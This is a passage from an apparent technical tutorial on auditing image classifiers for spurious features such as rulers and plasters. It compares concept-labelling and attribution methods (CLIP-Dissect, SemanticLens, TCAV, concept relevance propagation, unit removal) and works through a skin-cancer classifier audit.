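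Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the background of each test image with a random one. Chance accuracy was 0.5.

| How they trained the vector | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy with random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Difference of averages | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Matching the outline of the object | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Standard probe, one weight per channel | 0.85 | 0.57 |
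| Matching the outline, one weight per channel | 0.73 | 0.61 |

Pasting in a background creates an unusual image, which may explain part of the drop. Even so, the method that performs worst on ordinary images is among the best when the background does not help. The versions with one weight per channel cannot give more weight to particular locations in the image, and this restriction improved most results.

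Feature visualisation helped identify what the probes had learned instead. An image generated for the standard "car" vector contained vegetation and stretches of road. These features became much fainter when Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues subtracted the part the vector shared with the false-alarm vector. Attribution maps for "building" often highlighted the upper corners of the photograph, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene.

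A team can make such errors less likely by carefully choosing the images that lack the concept. For a "ruler" vector, the images without rulers should show the same kinds of moles and come from the same cameras as the images with rulers, so that the ruler is the only consistent difference.

### Labels from a vision-language model

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, dispensed with labelled images altogether. Their program takes a collection of photographs and a list of words, and works in three steps:

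1. Use CLIP to measure the similarity between every photograph and every word.
2. Record the unit's average activation for every photograph.
3. Choose the word whose similarities best match the unit's activations.

If the photographs that excite a unit most are also the ones most similar to "ruler", the unit gets that label. For the third step, they obtained the best results with a score of the form

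log *p*(word | *B*) − *λ* log *p*(word)

Here *B* is the set of photographs that excite the unit. The first term measures how well the word fits all of them, and the second subtracts how well it fits the top photographs of the layer's units in general. Without the second term, a word such as "picture" could score highest for every unit. The exact size of *B* is unknown, so the program uses the top 100 photographs and gives slightly less weight to lower-ranked ones.

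Units in the last layer can be used to test a labelling method, since each stands for a known class. Given the thousand ImageNet class names to choose from, CLIP-Dissect picked the right name for 95 per cent of ResNet-50's output units. Hidden units have no known class, so Oikarinen and Weng examined the labels that CLIP-Dissect gave 500 random ones from a list of 20,000 common English words. They judged 65.5 per cent of the labels to be a good match. CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours.

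CLIP-Dissect can label a unit with a concept that appears in none of the photographs. With a collection that contained no dogs, it assigned the right breed to 46 of 118 dog units in the last layer. An overlap score would be zero here. An auditor should still treat such a label as a guess until someone has tested the unit on pictures of the breed.

The method ignores where in the picture a unit is active, which makes it harder to label simple local patterns. It also depends on what CLIP has learned, and Oikarinen and Weng warn that it may fail in specialised fields such as astronomy. A dermatology team would have to add "ragged border" to the word list, because it is not a single common word.

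### Valid and spurious alignment scores

CLIP-Dissect searches for the best word for a unit, but an auditor who already has lists of valid and spurious concepts can compare the unit with those directly. SemanticLens, the auditing system by Dreyer and colleagues, does this with the average of the lists of numbers, or embeddings, that a vision-language model *F* produces for the unit's *m* cropped dataset examples *x*:

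*ϑ* = (1/*m*) · Σ *F*(*x*ᵢ)

Averaging weakens whatever appears in only a few crops, such as an occasional background. The same model turns each concept on the lists into an embedding *c*, from either a text or example images. The unit's two alignment scores are

*a*(valid) = max [*s*(*c*, *ϑ*) − *s*(∅, *ϑ*)] over all valid concepts

*a*(spurious) = max [*s*(*c*, *ϑ*) − *s*(∅, *ϑ*)] over all spurious concepts

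where *s* is the cosine similarity. The symbol ∅ stands for a baseline, for example the embedding of a text template with no concept filled in. The baseline is necessary because almost any text has some similarity to almost any picture.

Suppose a unit in a skin-lesion network has a similarity of 0.31 to "ragged border", the closest valid concept, 0.18 to "ruler", the closest spurious one, and 0.22 to the baseline, an empty text. Its valid score is 0.31 − 0.22 = +0.09, and its spurious score is 0.18 − 0.22 = −0.04. The unit therefore matches the valid concept better than it matches the empty text, and the spurious concept worse. If both scores were positive, the unit might respond to a mixture, or to two things that always appear together. If both were negative, it would match neither list, and somebody would have to examine it by eye.

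A threshold of zero offers little protection against chance matches. Because the formula takes the highest value on each list, a longer list makes a positive score more likely. If each of 20 spurious concepts had an independent 5 per cent chance of exceeding the baseline for an unrelated unit, 64 per cent of such units would have a positive spurious score. The team can set a better threshold by scoring sets of random photographs, like the decoys in the review protocol, and seeing how high their scores go.

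### Comparing the methods

| Method | What people have to supply | Vocabulary | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Outlines of every concept | The labelled concepts | Missing concepts and the choice of threshold |
| Net2Vec | Outlines, with enough examples to train on | The labelled concepts | Rare or very small concepts |
| Concept activation vectors | Images with and without each concept | Any concept with enough example images | Backgrounds that accompany the concept |
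| CLIP-Dissect | A list of words and unlabelled images | Any words | Gaps and biases in CLIP |
| SemanticLens | Lists of concepts and unlabelled images | Any text or example image | Gaps and biases in the vision-language model, and things that recur in the crops |

The choice of scoring method depends largely on the work involved. A team with hundreds of units can sort them with a vision-language model in minutes, then draw outlines only for the concepts in its requirements. If a presence requirement depends on the result, the final score should come from the outlines, since nobody can inspect how CLIP arrived at a similarity. The two scores are not interchangeable, because an IoU of 0.3 measures overlap in area and a cosine similarity of 0.3 can't be read that way.

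### Whether the labels describe the unit

A good label should let someone predict which images activate the unit. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) describes how a program might label a unit in a chest X-ray network "lung opacity" when the unit responds to hospital markings. A doctor would then trust a diagnosis for the wrong reason.

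Whether a test exposes a bad label depends on the measure it uses. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six photographs, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit that responds to pets.

| Label | Share of activating images that fit the label | Share of images fitting the label that activate the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
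| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The measure in the second column does not distinguish "pet" from "animal", and the one in the third does not distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat". Only the IoU identifies the right label. Bau and colleagues asked people whether a label fits the images that activate a unit most, which amounts to using the second column alone. With this check, people can approve the label "skin lesion" for a unit that responds only to lesions with rulers.

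Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests and applied them to 18 measures. One test randomly deletes half of a unit's correct labels, and the other adds as many false labels as there are true ones. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five measures passed: IoU, the closely related F1 score, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Plain accuracy failed both tests because most images neither contain the concept nor activate the unit. If rulers appear in 1 per cent of photographs, a unit that never activates matches the label "ruler" 99 per cent of the time. Tests on images generated from the label are biased towards labels that are too narrow.

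Even a sound measure needs enough images. For whole images sorted into active or inactive, with or without the concept, Yan and colleagues give a margin of error for the IoU of

√(ln(2/*δ*) / (2*n*))

where *n* is the number of images that activate the unit or contain the concept, and *δ* is the accepted risk of being wrong. With 100 such images and a risk of 5 per cent, the margin is 0.14, so a measured IoU of 0.40 could really be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.54. If the program chose the label from a list of 1,000, the margin grows to 0.23, because one of many wrong labels may score well by luck. To reduce it to 0.05 for a single concept takes about 740 images. The formula covers the worst case, so the real error is usually smaller. Yan and colleagues also propose relabelling the unit on many random resamples of the images to obtain a set of plausible labels. If "ruler" and "hair" both remain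 in the set, the team should collect more images before choosing.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, tested how well labels from five methods describe units over their whole range of activations, using 100 units each from a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Crowdworkers marked which photographs contained the concept named in the label, and the researchers estimated how well these answers correlated with the unit's activations. Checking every photograph would have cost about 600 dollars per label. The researchers instead selected about the 90 most informative photographs for each label, corrected the estimate for this selection, and spent 72 cents per label.

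The best method, Linear Explanations, reached an average correlation of 0.19, followed by CLIP-Dissect with 0.16. The other three, two of which use large language models to write the labels, all scored about 0.12. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in activation that a label accounts for, and it is less than 4 per cent even for the best method. The labels are somewhat better than these figures suggest, because a yes-or-no label cannot reproduce a graded activation and the crowdworkers made errors in about 13 per cent of their answers. But the labels are still far from accurate enough for an auditor to use in place of the unit.

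One explanation is that most methods look only at the strongest activations. Linear Explanations fits the whole range and can describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × "dog" + 2 × "cat". In an automatic test on the transformer, allowing about two concepts per unit instead of one raised the correlation from 0.30 to 0.35. *LINE* (2026), a newer method that uses a language model to improve a label over several rounds, has a related weakness. The paper acknowledges that for a polysemantic unit, the search may follow only one of the unit's concepts.

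Another cause of wrong labels is that things appear together. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, describe a unit that several methods labelled "spider", although it responded to webs. Their remedy pairs each image that excites the unit with a similar one that does not, then removes what the two share. If *p* is the embedding of the first image and *q* that of the second, both scaled to length 1, the corrected embedding is

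*p* − *γ* · (*p* · *q*) · *q*

Suppose a unit responds to cardboard boxes, in a dataset where cats often sit in them. In a simplified space with one axis for boxes and one for cats, let *p* be (0.6, 0.8) and let *q*, which represents a cat without a box, be (0, 1). Their dot product is 0.8. With *γ* = 1 the result is (0.6, 0), which has no cat component. With *γ* = 0.5 the result is (0.6, 0.4), so the cat component remains but is now smaller than the box component.

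To test the labels, Bouanani and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures of each one and measured how strongly they activated the unit. For ResNet50, the average activation, as a share of the unit's maximum on real images, was 28 per cent with SemanticLens labels, 31 per cent with CLIP-Dissect and 34 per cent with the new method at *γ* = 1. The gain is modest, and this kind of test favours narrow labels. The subtraction can also remove too much. It changed one correct label from "elephant" to "elephant tree", a plant, because the paired images showed other animals in the same habitat and subtracting them removed everything to do with animals.

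Vision-language models represent photographs of skin lesions very similarly. In that setting, the paired images had an average similarity of 0.96, and *γ* = 0.5 worked better than full subtraction. The method also needs suitable pairs, which a dataset can't provide if, for example, every photograph of a suspicious mole contains a ruler.

### Why a high score does not show that the concept is used

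All these scores compare a unit's activations with the content of images. None accounts for what the later layers do with the activations. A ruler unit could have an IoU of 0.9 and still have no effect on the diagnosis if the next layer multiplies its output by zero.

Matching scores can change greatly without any change in a network's decisions. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 channels in the fifth layer of AlexNet with 256 random mixtures of the same channels. The mixing was reversible, so later layers could undo it and leave the network's answers unchanged. Yet the number of different concepts that the units matched fell by 80 per cent. This supports starting an audit with the original channels, since they match concepts far better than random mixtures do. It also means that a matching score, high or low, does not show how a network reaches its answers.

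Similar labels are also weak evidence of influence. Oikarinen and Weng compared the labels of units in the last hidden layer of ResNet-50 with the classes they feed into. Larger weights tended to connect more similar concepts, but the correlation between weight and similarity was only 0.12 across all two million weights.

Dreyer and colleagues therefore combine the alignment scores with a relevance score, which estimates how much each unit contributes to a prediction. They tried this on the ImageNet class "ox" with a ResNet50. Their list of valid concepts included curved horns and a wide muzzle, and their list of spurious concepts included palm trees. Several units relevant to the class matched palm trees, carts or Indian people, all of which often appear in ImageNet's photographs of oxen. In an audit of 26 further classes, they found that each had at least one relevant unit that matched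 no valid concept.

They then generated images that contained the spurious concepts but no ox. When an image contained only one of the concepts, its class score for "ox" was almost always lower than for real photographs of oxen (AUC above 0.98). When it contained all three, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of the images. The palm-tree unit had the same alignment score in both cases, so the score could not have been used to predict how much a palm tree would matter in a particular image.

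## Measuring whether the decision depends on the feature

Four kinds of test can check whether a skin-lesion network's diagnoses depend on a unit that responds to rulers. Two calculate the influence of a unit or concept from the internal values of the unchanged network. The other two, which are stronger, change the network or the image and record what happens to the output.

### Sensitivity along a concept direction

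Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". It starts from the vector *v* for a concept such as "ruler", scaled to length 1. For an image *x* it computes

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*z*) · *v*

Here *z* stands for the layer's activations and *h* for the part of the network that turns them into the class score. The gradient ∇*h* lists how fast the score changes with each activation, so *S* is the rate at which the score rises when the activations move slightly towards the concept.

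The ruler vector (4, 0) from the earlier example becomes (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. Suppose that, for one photograph, the "malignant" score rises by 0.5 per unit increase in the first channel and falls by 0.2 per unit increase in the second. Then *S* = 0.5 · 1 − 0.2 · 0 = 0.5, so a slightly stronger ruler signal would make a diagnosis of cancer more likely.

The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which *S* is positive. If *S* is positive for 180 of 200 photographs of malignant lesions, the score is 0.9. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) gives the usual reading: a score near 1 means the concept pushes the network towards the class, a low score means it pushes the network away, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

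A vector trained on meaningless images can also get a high score by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore train the concept vector many times, typically 500, each time against a different set of random images. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs significantly from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) compares 30 concept vectors with vectors trained to separate one random set from another. This is safer than assuming that the random vectors average 0.5, although they are usually close. In one layer of GoogLeNet, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the significance test.

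TCAV also supported the suspicion about dumbbells. Using only 30 pictures per concept, Kim and colleagues found that "arms" mattered more to the dumbbell class than the other concepts they tested.

They also checked TCAV scores against a separate measure of what networks relied on. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written in each picture. In one training set the word always named the class, and in the others a random word replaced it in some of the pictures. They then used accuracy on photographs without captions to measure how much each network relied on the picture itself. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV scores agreed. For cucumbers, the picture became more important as the captions became less reliable, and the picture's TCAV score rose too. Fifty crowdworkers who saw attribution maps from two of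 the networks correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would be right half the time.

In one example, a network graded eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from 0 (none) to 4. For grade 1, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2. The network did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2, and the doctor Kim and colleagues consulted wanted the network to give these aneurysms less weight.

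TCAV has several weaknesses as evidence for a requirement. It counts only the sign of *S*, so a concept with a tiny but consistent influence can get a score of 1. If a concept has no influence, *S* hovers around zero, and a slightly different set of example images can reverse its sign. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, show that collecting more examples does not solve this problem, because the vector becomes more stable but the sign remains a coin toss. They replace the yes-or-no vote of each image with

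Φ(*S*/*τ*)

where *τ* is the standard deviation of *S* that results from the choice of examples, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An image with *S* = 2*τ* then counts as 0.98 of a vote, and one with *S* = 0.1*τ* as 0.54, which is almost neutral. They also advise using all the examples to train one good vector instead of dividing them among many.

The vector may also point in the wrong direction. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows that vectors from the usual linear classifiers can point so far from the concept that the TCAV score becomes arbitrary. In its simplest example, the difference between the average activations gave the right direction. Even a stable vector can include the concept's usual surroundings, as Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed for "car" and roads. A high score for "ruler" could therefore come from the type of mole that doctors usually measure.

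Finally, *S* describes only the effect of a very small change. Suppose the "malignant" score is min(1, 2*x*), where *x* is the ruler activation. The score stays at 1 when *x* is above 0.5, so at *x* = 0.8, *S* is 0 and the photograph counts as unaffected, although removing the ruler would lower the score from 1 to 0.

### Tracing a score back through chosen units

Concept relevance propagation instead divides up the score that the network actually gave. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the class score and passes it back one layer at a time. A unit *j* with relevance *R*ⱼ gives each unit *i* in the layer below it the share

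*R*ᵢ←ⱼ = (*a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ / *z*ⱼ) · *R*ⱼ

where *a*ᵢ is the lower unit's activation, *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight between the two, and *z*ⱼ is the sum of all the products *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ that reach unit *j*. Suppose that three units feed the "malignant" score:

| Unit | Activation | Weight | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Ragged border | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Hair | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | | | 6 |

The ruler unit accounts for 3 of the score's 6 points. If a tick-mark unit supplied three quarters of the ruler unit's input and a straight-edge unit supplied the rest, their shares of those 3 points are 2.25 and 0.75. The total stays the same from layer to layer.

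*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) added a filter to this procedure. To examine the ruler unit, the program sets the relevance of every other unit in the same layer to zero, then continues towards the pixels. The resulting map shows where in the image the evidence for the ruler unit lies, and its values add up to 3. An ordinary attribution map would combine the ruler, the border and the hair.

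*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) points out that the relevance at the output is usually not normalised. Relevance values therefore grow with the class score, so it makes sense to compare photographs by shares of the total relevance. The method also works for networks that locate objects. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) starts from an object's detection score, so an engineer could trace the detection of a single pedestrian in the same way.

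Dataset examples can also be chosen by relevance instead of activation. Achtibat and colleagues examined a photograph of a safe with a watermark across it, using a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. The images that activated the involved channels most strongly suggested that these channels responded to white strokes in general. The images in which the same channels were most relevant showed that the network used them to detect written characters.

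One of these channels also contributed to "whistle", "mop" and "can opener", because ImageNet's photographs of these objects have similar watermarks. For "puma" and "spider web", it responded to the whiskers and the web, which are legitimate evidence. A unit may therefore be spurious for one class and valid for another, so an exclusion requirement should name the class.

Units whose visualisations look alike can also have opposite effects. Achtibat and colleagues found four channels that responded to buttons or keys. Two channels for round buttons supported "remote control" and counted against "laptop", whereas a channel for keyboard keys did the reverse. The activation maps were partly similar, so they would not have revealed the difference.

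In a test with 25 people per method, participants judged whether a black border around a photograph had influenced the network's prediction. With concept relevance propagation, they recognised an influence in 89 per cent of cases and its absence in 73 per cent. With Grad-CAM, the next best method, the figures were 75 and 53 per cent. The participants knew which artefact to look for, which made the task easier than a real audit.

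However, relevance scores do not show what the network would do without a unit. In the table, removing the ruler unit would lower the score by exactly 3, because the last layer adds up its inputs. But removing a unit further back also changes the inputs to later layers, and other units may compensate. When Achtibat and colleagues switched off the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark, they found that these channels had helped the network recognise the safe but were not decisive.

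### Removing a unit

Diviš and Hrúz (2021), in *Neural Criticality*, turned removal into a systematic procedure called the Neurons' Criticality Analysis. Their motive came from the car industry, where engineers look for single points of failure, parts whose failure alone can be fatal. In conventional software, engineers find the critical modules by tracing signals through the program. Diviš and Hrúz knew of no equivalent for convolutional networks, so they asked whether losing one filter could change a network's answer.

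The program first records the network's confidence in the correct class for an image. It then sets all the weights of one filter to zero, runs the image again and restores the filter. It repeats this for every filter and every test image. Each run receives a criticality score:

| Result without the filter | Criticality |
|---|---|
| Correct class, with confidence lower by at least *τ* | The drop in confidence |
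| Wrong class, with confidence *p* below 0.5 | 1 / (1 − *p*) |
| Wrong class, with confidence of 0.5 or more | 2 |
| Any other result | 0 |

If the confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.65, the criticality is 0.25. If the network switches to a wrong class with a confidence of 0.4, the criticality is 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67. A value above 1 means that removing one filter changed the predicted class. Diviš and Hrúz set the threshold *τ* to 0 in their experiments, but expect a real project to derive a higher threshold from its hazard analysis. With *τ* = 0, they also recorded negative values for "anti-critical" filters, whose removal makes the network more confident in the correct class.

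They tested four networks trained on ImageNet with 150 images each of street signs and mountain bikes. VGG16 has 4,224 convolutional filters, so one class requires about 634,000 runs. They published these results for mountain bikes:

| Network | Criticality |
|---|---|
| VGG16 | Lowest of the four, spread over all layers |
| ResNet50V2 | Very small overall, with a peak in the early projection layers |
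| MobileNetV2 | Above 1 for several filters, with very high values in the first projection layers |
| EfficientNetB0 | Above 1 for many filters, with very high values in the first projection layers |

A projection layer condenses many channels into a few, so each of its filters carries a lot of information. Masking the 20 most critical filters greatly reduced accuracy only in MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0. Initial confidence was above 0.8 for every image, and losing a filter might change the answer more often for less clear images.

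Diviš and Hrúz suggest protecting critical filters, for example by storing their weights in two places in memory and comparing the copies. The analysis is less informative about which concepts the network relies on. A critical filter in an early projection layer may carry information about edges or colours that the network needs for almost everything, so the team can't conclude from its high score that the network relies on a forbidden concept. The team also has to look at pictures of what the filter responds to.

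A low score is even harder to interpret, because redundancy can hide dependence. Suppose three ruler units each add 2 to the "malignant" score, nothing else contributes to it, and the score for "benign" is 0:

| Ruler units removed | "Malignant" score | Probability of "malignant" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 1 | 4 | 98.2% |
| 2 | 2 | 88.1% |
| 3 | 0 | 50.0% |

Removing any one of the three units lowers the probability by less than 2 percentage points, so each has a criticality below 0.02, even though the diagnosis depends entirely on rulers. This is partly because the probability barely changes when it is close to 100 per cent. The class score is a better measure here because it falls by 2 each time. But if the next layer used only the strongest of the three units, removing one might not change the score either.

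Dreyer and colleagues found more units with similar concepts in larger networks. In a VGG-13, this redundancy also increased with dropout, a training method that switches off random units so that the network cannot rely on just a few. Similar pictures are a good basis for choosing which units to remove together, although they do not prove that the units do the same job, as the button channels show. Even removing units together may leave the network sensitive to a feature. After Dreyer and colleagues pruned 40 units from a skin-cancer classifier, it remained highly sensitive to artefacts such as rulers.

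The test also needs a comparison, since removing any group of units causes some damage. The plan for the pedestrian detector therefore compares removing the leg units with removing random groups of the same size from the same layer. Setting a unit to its average activation instead of zero is also worth trying, because later layers may rarely receive a constant zero. If the unit responds to several concepts, neither replacement value shows which of them caused the change.

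### Testing images that contain only the suspect feature

A team can avoid redundancy by leaving the network intact and changing the image. If rulers influence the diagnosis, testing the network on a photograph with a ruler should reveal this, however many units are involved. An ordinary test set is of little use here because it may contain few exceptions to the usual correlation, such as benign moles photographed with rulers. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that such scarcity made the choice between models unreliable.

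In the "ox" audit, Dreyer and colleagues used concept relevance propagation to find the units that mattered, and Stable Diffusion to generate the missing images of palm trees, carts and Indian people without an ox.

The AUC in this test is the chance that a real ox gets a higher "ox" score than a generated image, so a high AUC is reassuring. Suppose three real oxen score 9, 8 and 6, and three generated images score 7, 3 and 2. The ox scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairings of a real ox with a generated image, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89.

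The AUC fell from above 0.98 for single features to 0.91 for the combination of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees. So the share of pairs in which an image without an ox scored higher than one with an ox rose from less than 2 per cent to about 9 per cent. Testing one feature at a time would have missed most of this effect. Ten suspect features have 1,023 possible combinations, so a team might start with pairs and triples of the most relevant ones.

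A second network, a VGG-16, served as a check on the relevance scores. It also had relevant units for carts and savanna, but none for palm trees. With a person pulling a cart through savanna, the AUC was below 0.9 for both networks. When palm trees replaced the savanna, the ResNet reacted much more strongly than the VGG-16, as expected from the relevance scores.

An AUC close to 1 does not show that a network meets an exclusion requirement. Suppose that empty fields score 1 for "ox", fields with palm trees score 4 and real oxen score 9. The AUC for separating oxen from palm trees is 1, although palm trees raise the score by 3. It shows only that palm trees alone score lower than oxen. To show that palm trees have no influence, the team has to measure how the score changes between paired images that differ only in the palm trees.

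Someone also has to inspect the generated images. A generator trained on photographs of ox carts may add an unrequested ox, which would lower the AUC for a legitimate reason. Generated images may also differ from photographs in ways that affect the score. Pasting the feature into real photographs avoids some of these problems but leaves visible edges, so the team should also paste in a harmless object of the same size for comparison.

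All 26 further classes in the audit had relevant units for spurious or background features, such as snow for "shovel", children for "screwdriver" and Black people for "steel drum". This result is based on relevance and alignment scores, so it does not show how much snow alone would raise the "shovel" score. It also depends on the lists of valid concepts. The list for "red fox" included "running through snow", so a unit that responded to snow could have counted as valid. A team that wants to find such backgrounds has to keep them off the list of valid concepts.

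### Matching the tests to the requirements

A presence requirement needs none of these tests, because it only asks whether the network represents a concept. The other four forms concern how the network responds or decides:

| Test | Forms of requirement | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV | First evidence for reliance or exclusion, for a whole class | The size of the effect, influences that have levelled off, and errors in the concept vector |
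| Concept relevance propagation | First evidence for reliance; finding units that may violate an exclusion requirement | What the network would do without the unit |
| Removing units | Reliance | Redundant units, and which concept matters in a polysemantic unit |
| New test images | Exclusion, relation and invariance; reliance if the images lack the required feature | Features and combinations that nobody thought to test, and the units responsible |

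When the tests disagree, the way they disagree can suggest the cause. If a ruler unit has a high relevance score but removing it changes little, the team should look for other ruler units and remove them all together. If removing all the known ruler units changes little but adding a ruler to a photograph still raises the "malignant" score, the network detects rulers in a way the team has not found. The network then fails the exclusion requirement, even though the team has no picture of a unit that shows why.

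## A worked audit of a skin-cancer classifier

Dreyer and colleagues audited a skin-cancer classifier from the requirements to the repair. They found units that responded to rulers, plasters and red skin, and the network used these units in its diagnoses. Switching the units off hardly reduced the network's sensitivity to these features, but retraining it did reduce that sensitivity. They posted the study as a preprint in January 2025, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it on 14 August 2025, according to Fraunhofer HHI (2025), the German research institute responsible for the study.

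### The network and the requirements

The network was a VGG-16 trained on ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 close-up photographs of skin lesions taken through a dermatoscope, an illuminated magnifying glass. Dreyer and colleagues kept melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, as one class and merged all other diagnoses into a second class, "other". The second class contains harmless moles but also basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, which are cancers, so an "other" label does not mean that the patient is healthy.

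The audit had two requirements. The presence requirement was that the network should have learned the signs dermatologists use to recognise melanoma. The exclusion requirement was that red skin, plasters and rulers in the background should not influence the result.

### From the ABCDE rule to a list of concepts

Dermatologists summarise the visible signs of melanoma in the ABCDE rule. Dreyer and colleagues turned each letter into short phrases that a vision-language model can compare with pictures:

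| Letter | Warning sign | Some of the phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | The two halves of the lesion do not match | asymmetric lesion, irregular dark streaks |
| Border | The edge is uneven or hard to make out | ragged border, notched border |
| Colour | The lesion has several colours | blue-white veil, shades of black and brown |
| Diameter | The lesion is large, often taken as more than 6 mm | large lesion, larger than 6mm |
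| Evolving | The lesion changes over time | crusty surface, bleeding, growing |

The last two letters do not translate well. Evolution is change over time, which a single photograph cannot show. The list used "crusty surface" as a proxy because a changing lesion may form a crust, but a scratched lesion may form one too. The list also included "changing" and "growing", which have the same problem as evolution. To test this part of the rule properly, a team would need pairs of photographs of the same lesion, taken months apart, and a network that takes both as input.

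The program resized every photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, so the network's input showed how much of the frame a lesion filled but not its diameter in millimetres. The most direct clue to the real diameter is a scale bar in the picture, which the second requirement forbids the network to use.

A further list described features the network might legitimately use to recognise "other" lesions, such as a regular border, a uniform colour or the large blue-grey nests typical of basal cell carcinoma. "Crystalline structures", which can indicate either class, appeared on both this list and the one for melanoma.

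The spurious list came from artefacts that earlier studies had reported: hair, plasters, red skin, rulers and other scales, ink marks on the skin, reflections, fingernails and vignetting (the dark corners that some dermatoscopes leave in a photograph). Some valid terms were very similar to spurious ones. "Vascular blush" was listed as valid and "redness of the skin" as spurious, while "white dots" was valid and "white spots" spurious. A dermatologist can explain these differences, but a vision-language model may embed both terms in a pair close to the same images.

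### The units and the classes they served

Dreyer and colleagues examined the 512 units of the last feature layer. They represented each unit by only the 20 photographs that excited it most, because the test set had 2,533 images. On average, the twentieth photograph still excited its unit to more than 40 per cent of the unit's maximum. They used WhyLesionCLIP, a vision-language model trained on skin lesions, to compare these photographs with the lists.

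Generated images might have been a poor substitute for real photographs here. In the master's thesis *Unveiling CNN Layer Contributions*, Mukaj (2024) generated images for three networks trained on ISIC photographs and checked whether the networks processed them like real ones. The similarity stayed low throughout VGG16 but rose in the last layers of AlexNet.

To find out which class each unit served, Dreyer and colleagues computed its relevance scores on the test images. These were some of the matches:

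| Concept | List | Class that the unit supported |
|---|---|---|
| Blue-white veil, a hazy whitish-blue area on the lesion | Valid | Melanoma |
| Irregular streaks | Valid | Melanoma |
| Regular border | Valid | Other |
| Measurement scale bar (unit 403) | Spurious | Melanoma, by a small margin |
| Blue plaster (unit 508) | Spurious | Other, strongly |
| Red skin (unit 272) | Spurious | Other, strongly |

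The directions make sense given how the photographs were taken. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) report in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* that coloured plasters in ISIC 2019 mostly appear near benign lesions, and rulers and skin markers beside malignant ones. The plaster unit is more worrying for patients than the ruler unit, because a ruler may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, whereas a plaster beside a melanoma may lead the network to classify it as benign.

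An ordinary test could not have exposed this danger, because the test set contained no melanomas with plasters or red skin. Dreyer and colleagues had to make such images themselves.

### Pruning and retraining

For the first repair, Dreyer and colleagues labelled the units that matched spurious concepts and pruned them (40 of the 512) without further training.

For the second repair, they used the photographs that excited the spurious units to find training images containing artefacts, and removed those images. They then retrained the network while overlaying hand-made artefacts on randomly chosen photographs. If a plaster is equally likely to appear on a melanoma and on a mole, the network can no longer use it to reduce the training error.

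Both repairs slightly improved accuracy on test images without artefacts. The clearest gain was for melanoma, from 71.4 to 72.8 per cent. About 18 per cent of the photographs in ISIC 2019 show melanomas, so a test set of this size should contain around 450, and the gain would be about six more classified correctly. The safest conclusion is that neither repair reduced accuracy on clean images.

The repairs differed much more when Dreyer and colleagues added artefacts to clean test images. For rulers and plasters, they used a mask *M* with values between 0 and 1 that marked where the artefact lay in a real photograph *A*, and blended that part into a clean photograph *D*:

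*D*(new) = (1 − *M*) · *D* + *M* · *A*

Where the mask is 0.8, the new pixel is 80 per cent plaster and 20 per cent original image. For red skin, a uniform pink covers the whole photograph at 30 per cent opacity.

The pruned network remained highly sensitive to all three artefacts. Adding red still reduced its accuracy on non-melanoma images "by over 20%", which almost certainly means percentage points, since the accompanying chart shows the change in test accuracy. Only retraining greatly reduced this sensitivity, and it did so for all three.

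Retraining takes more work. It requires the training images, which a hospital that bought a finished network may not have, and the original training took 300 passes over the data. It also produces a new network, so the audit has to start again.

### Why the dependence survived the removal of the units

The pruned units were those whose strongest examples looked like artefacts. A unit that responds strongly to brown streaks and weakly to red skin would have been labelled "streaks" and kept. Many such weak responses can add up. Suppose a red tint changes the class score by 2 points through the 40 pruned units together, and by 0.01 points through each of the other 472. Those 472 units then contribute 4.7 points in total, so pruning removes less than a third of the effect.

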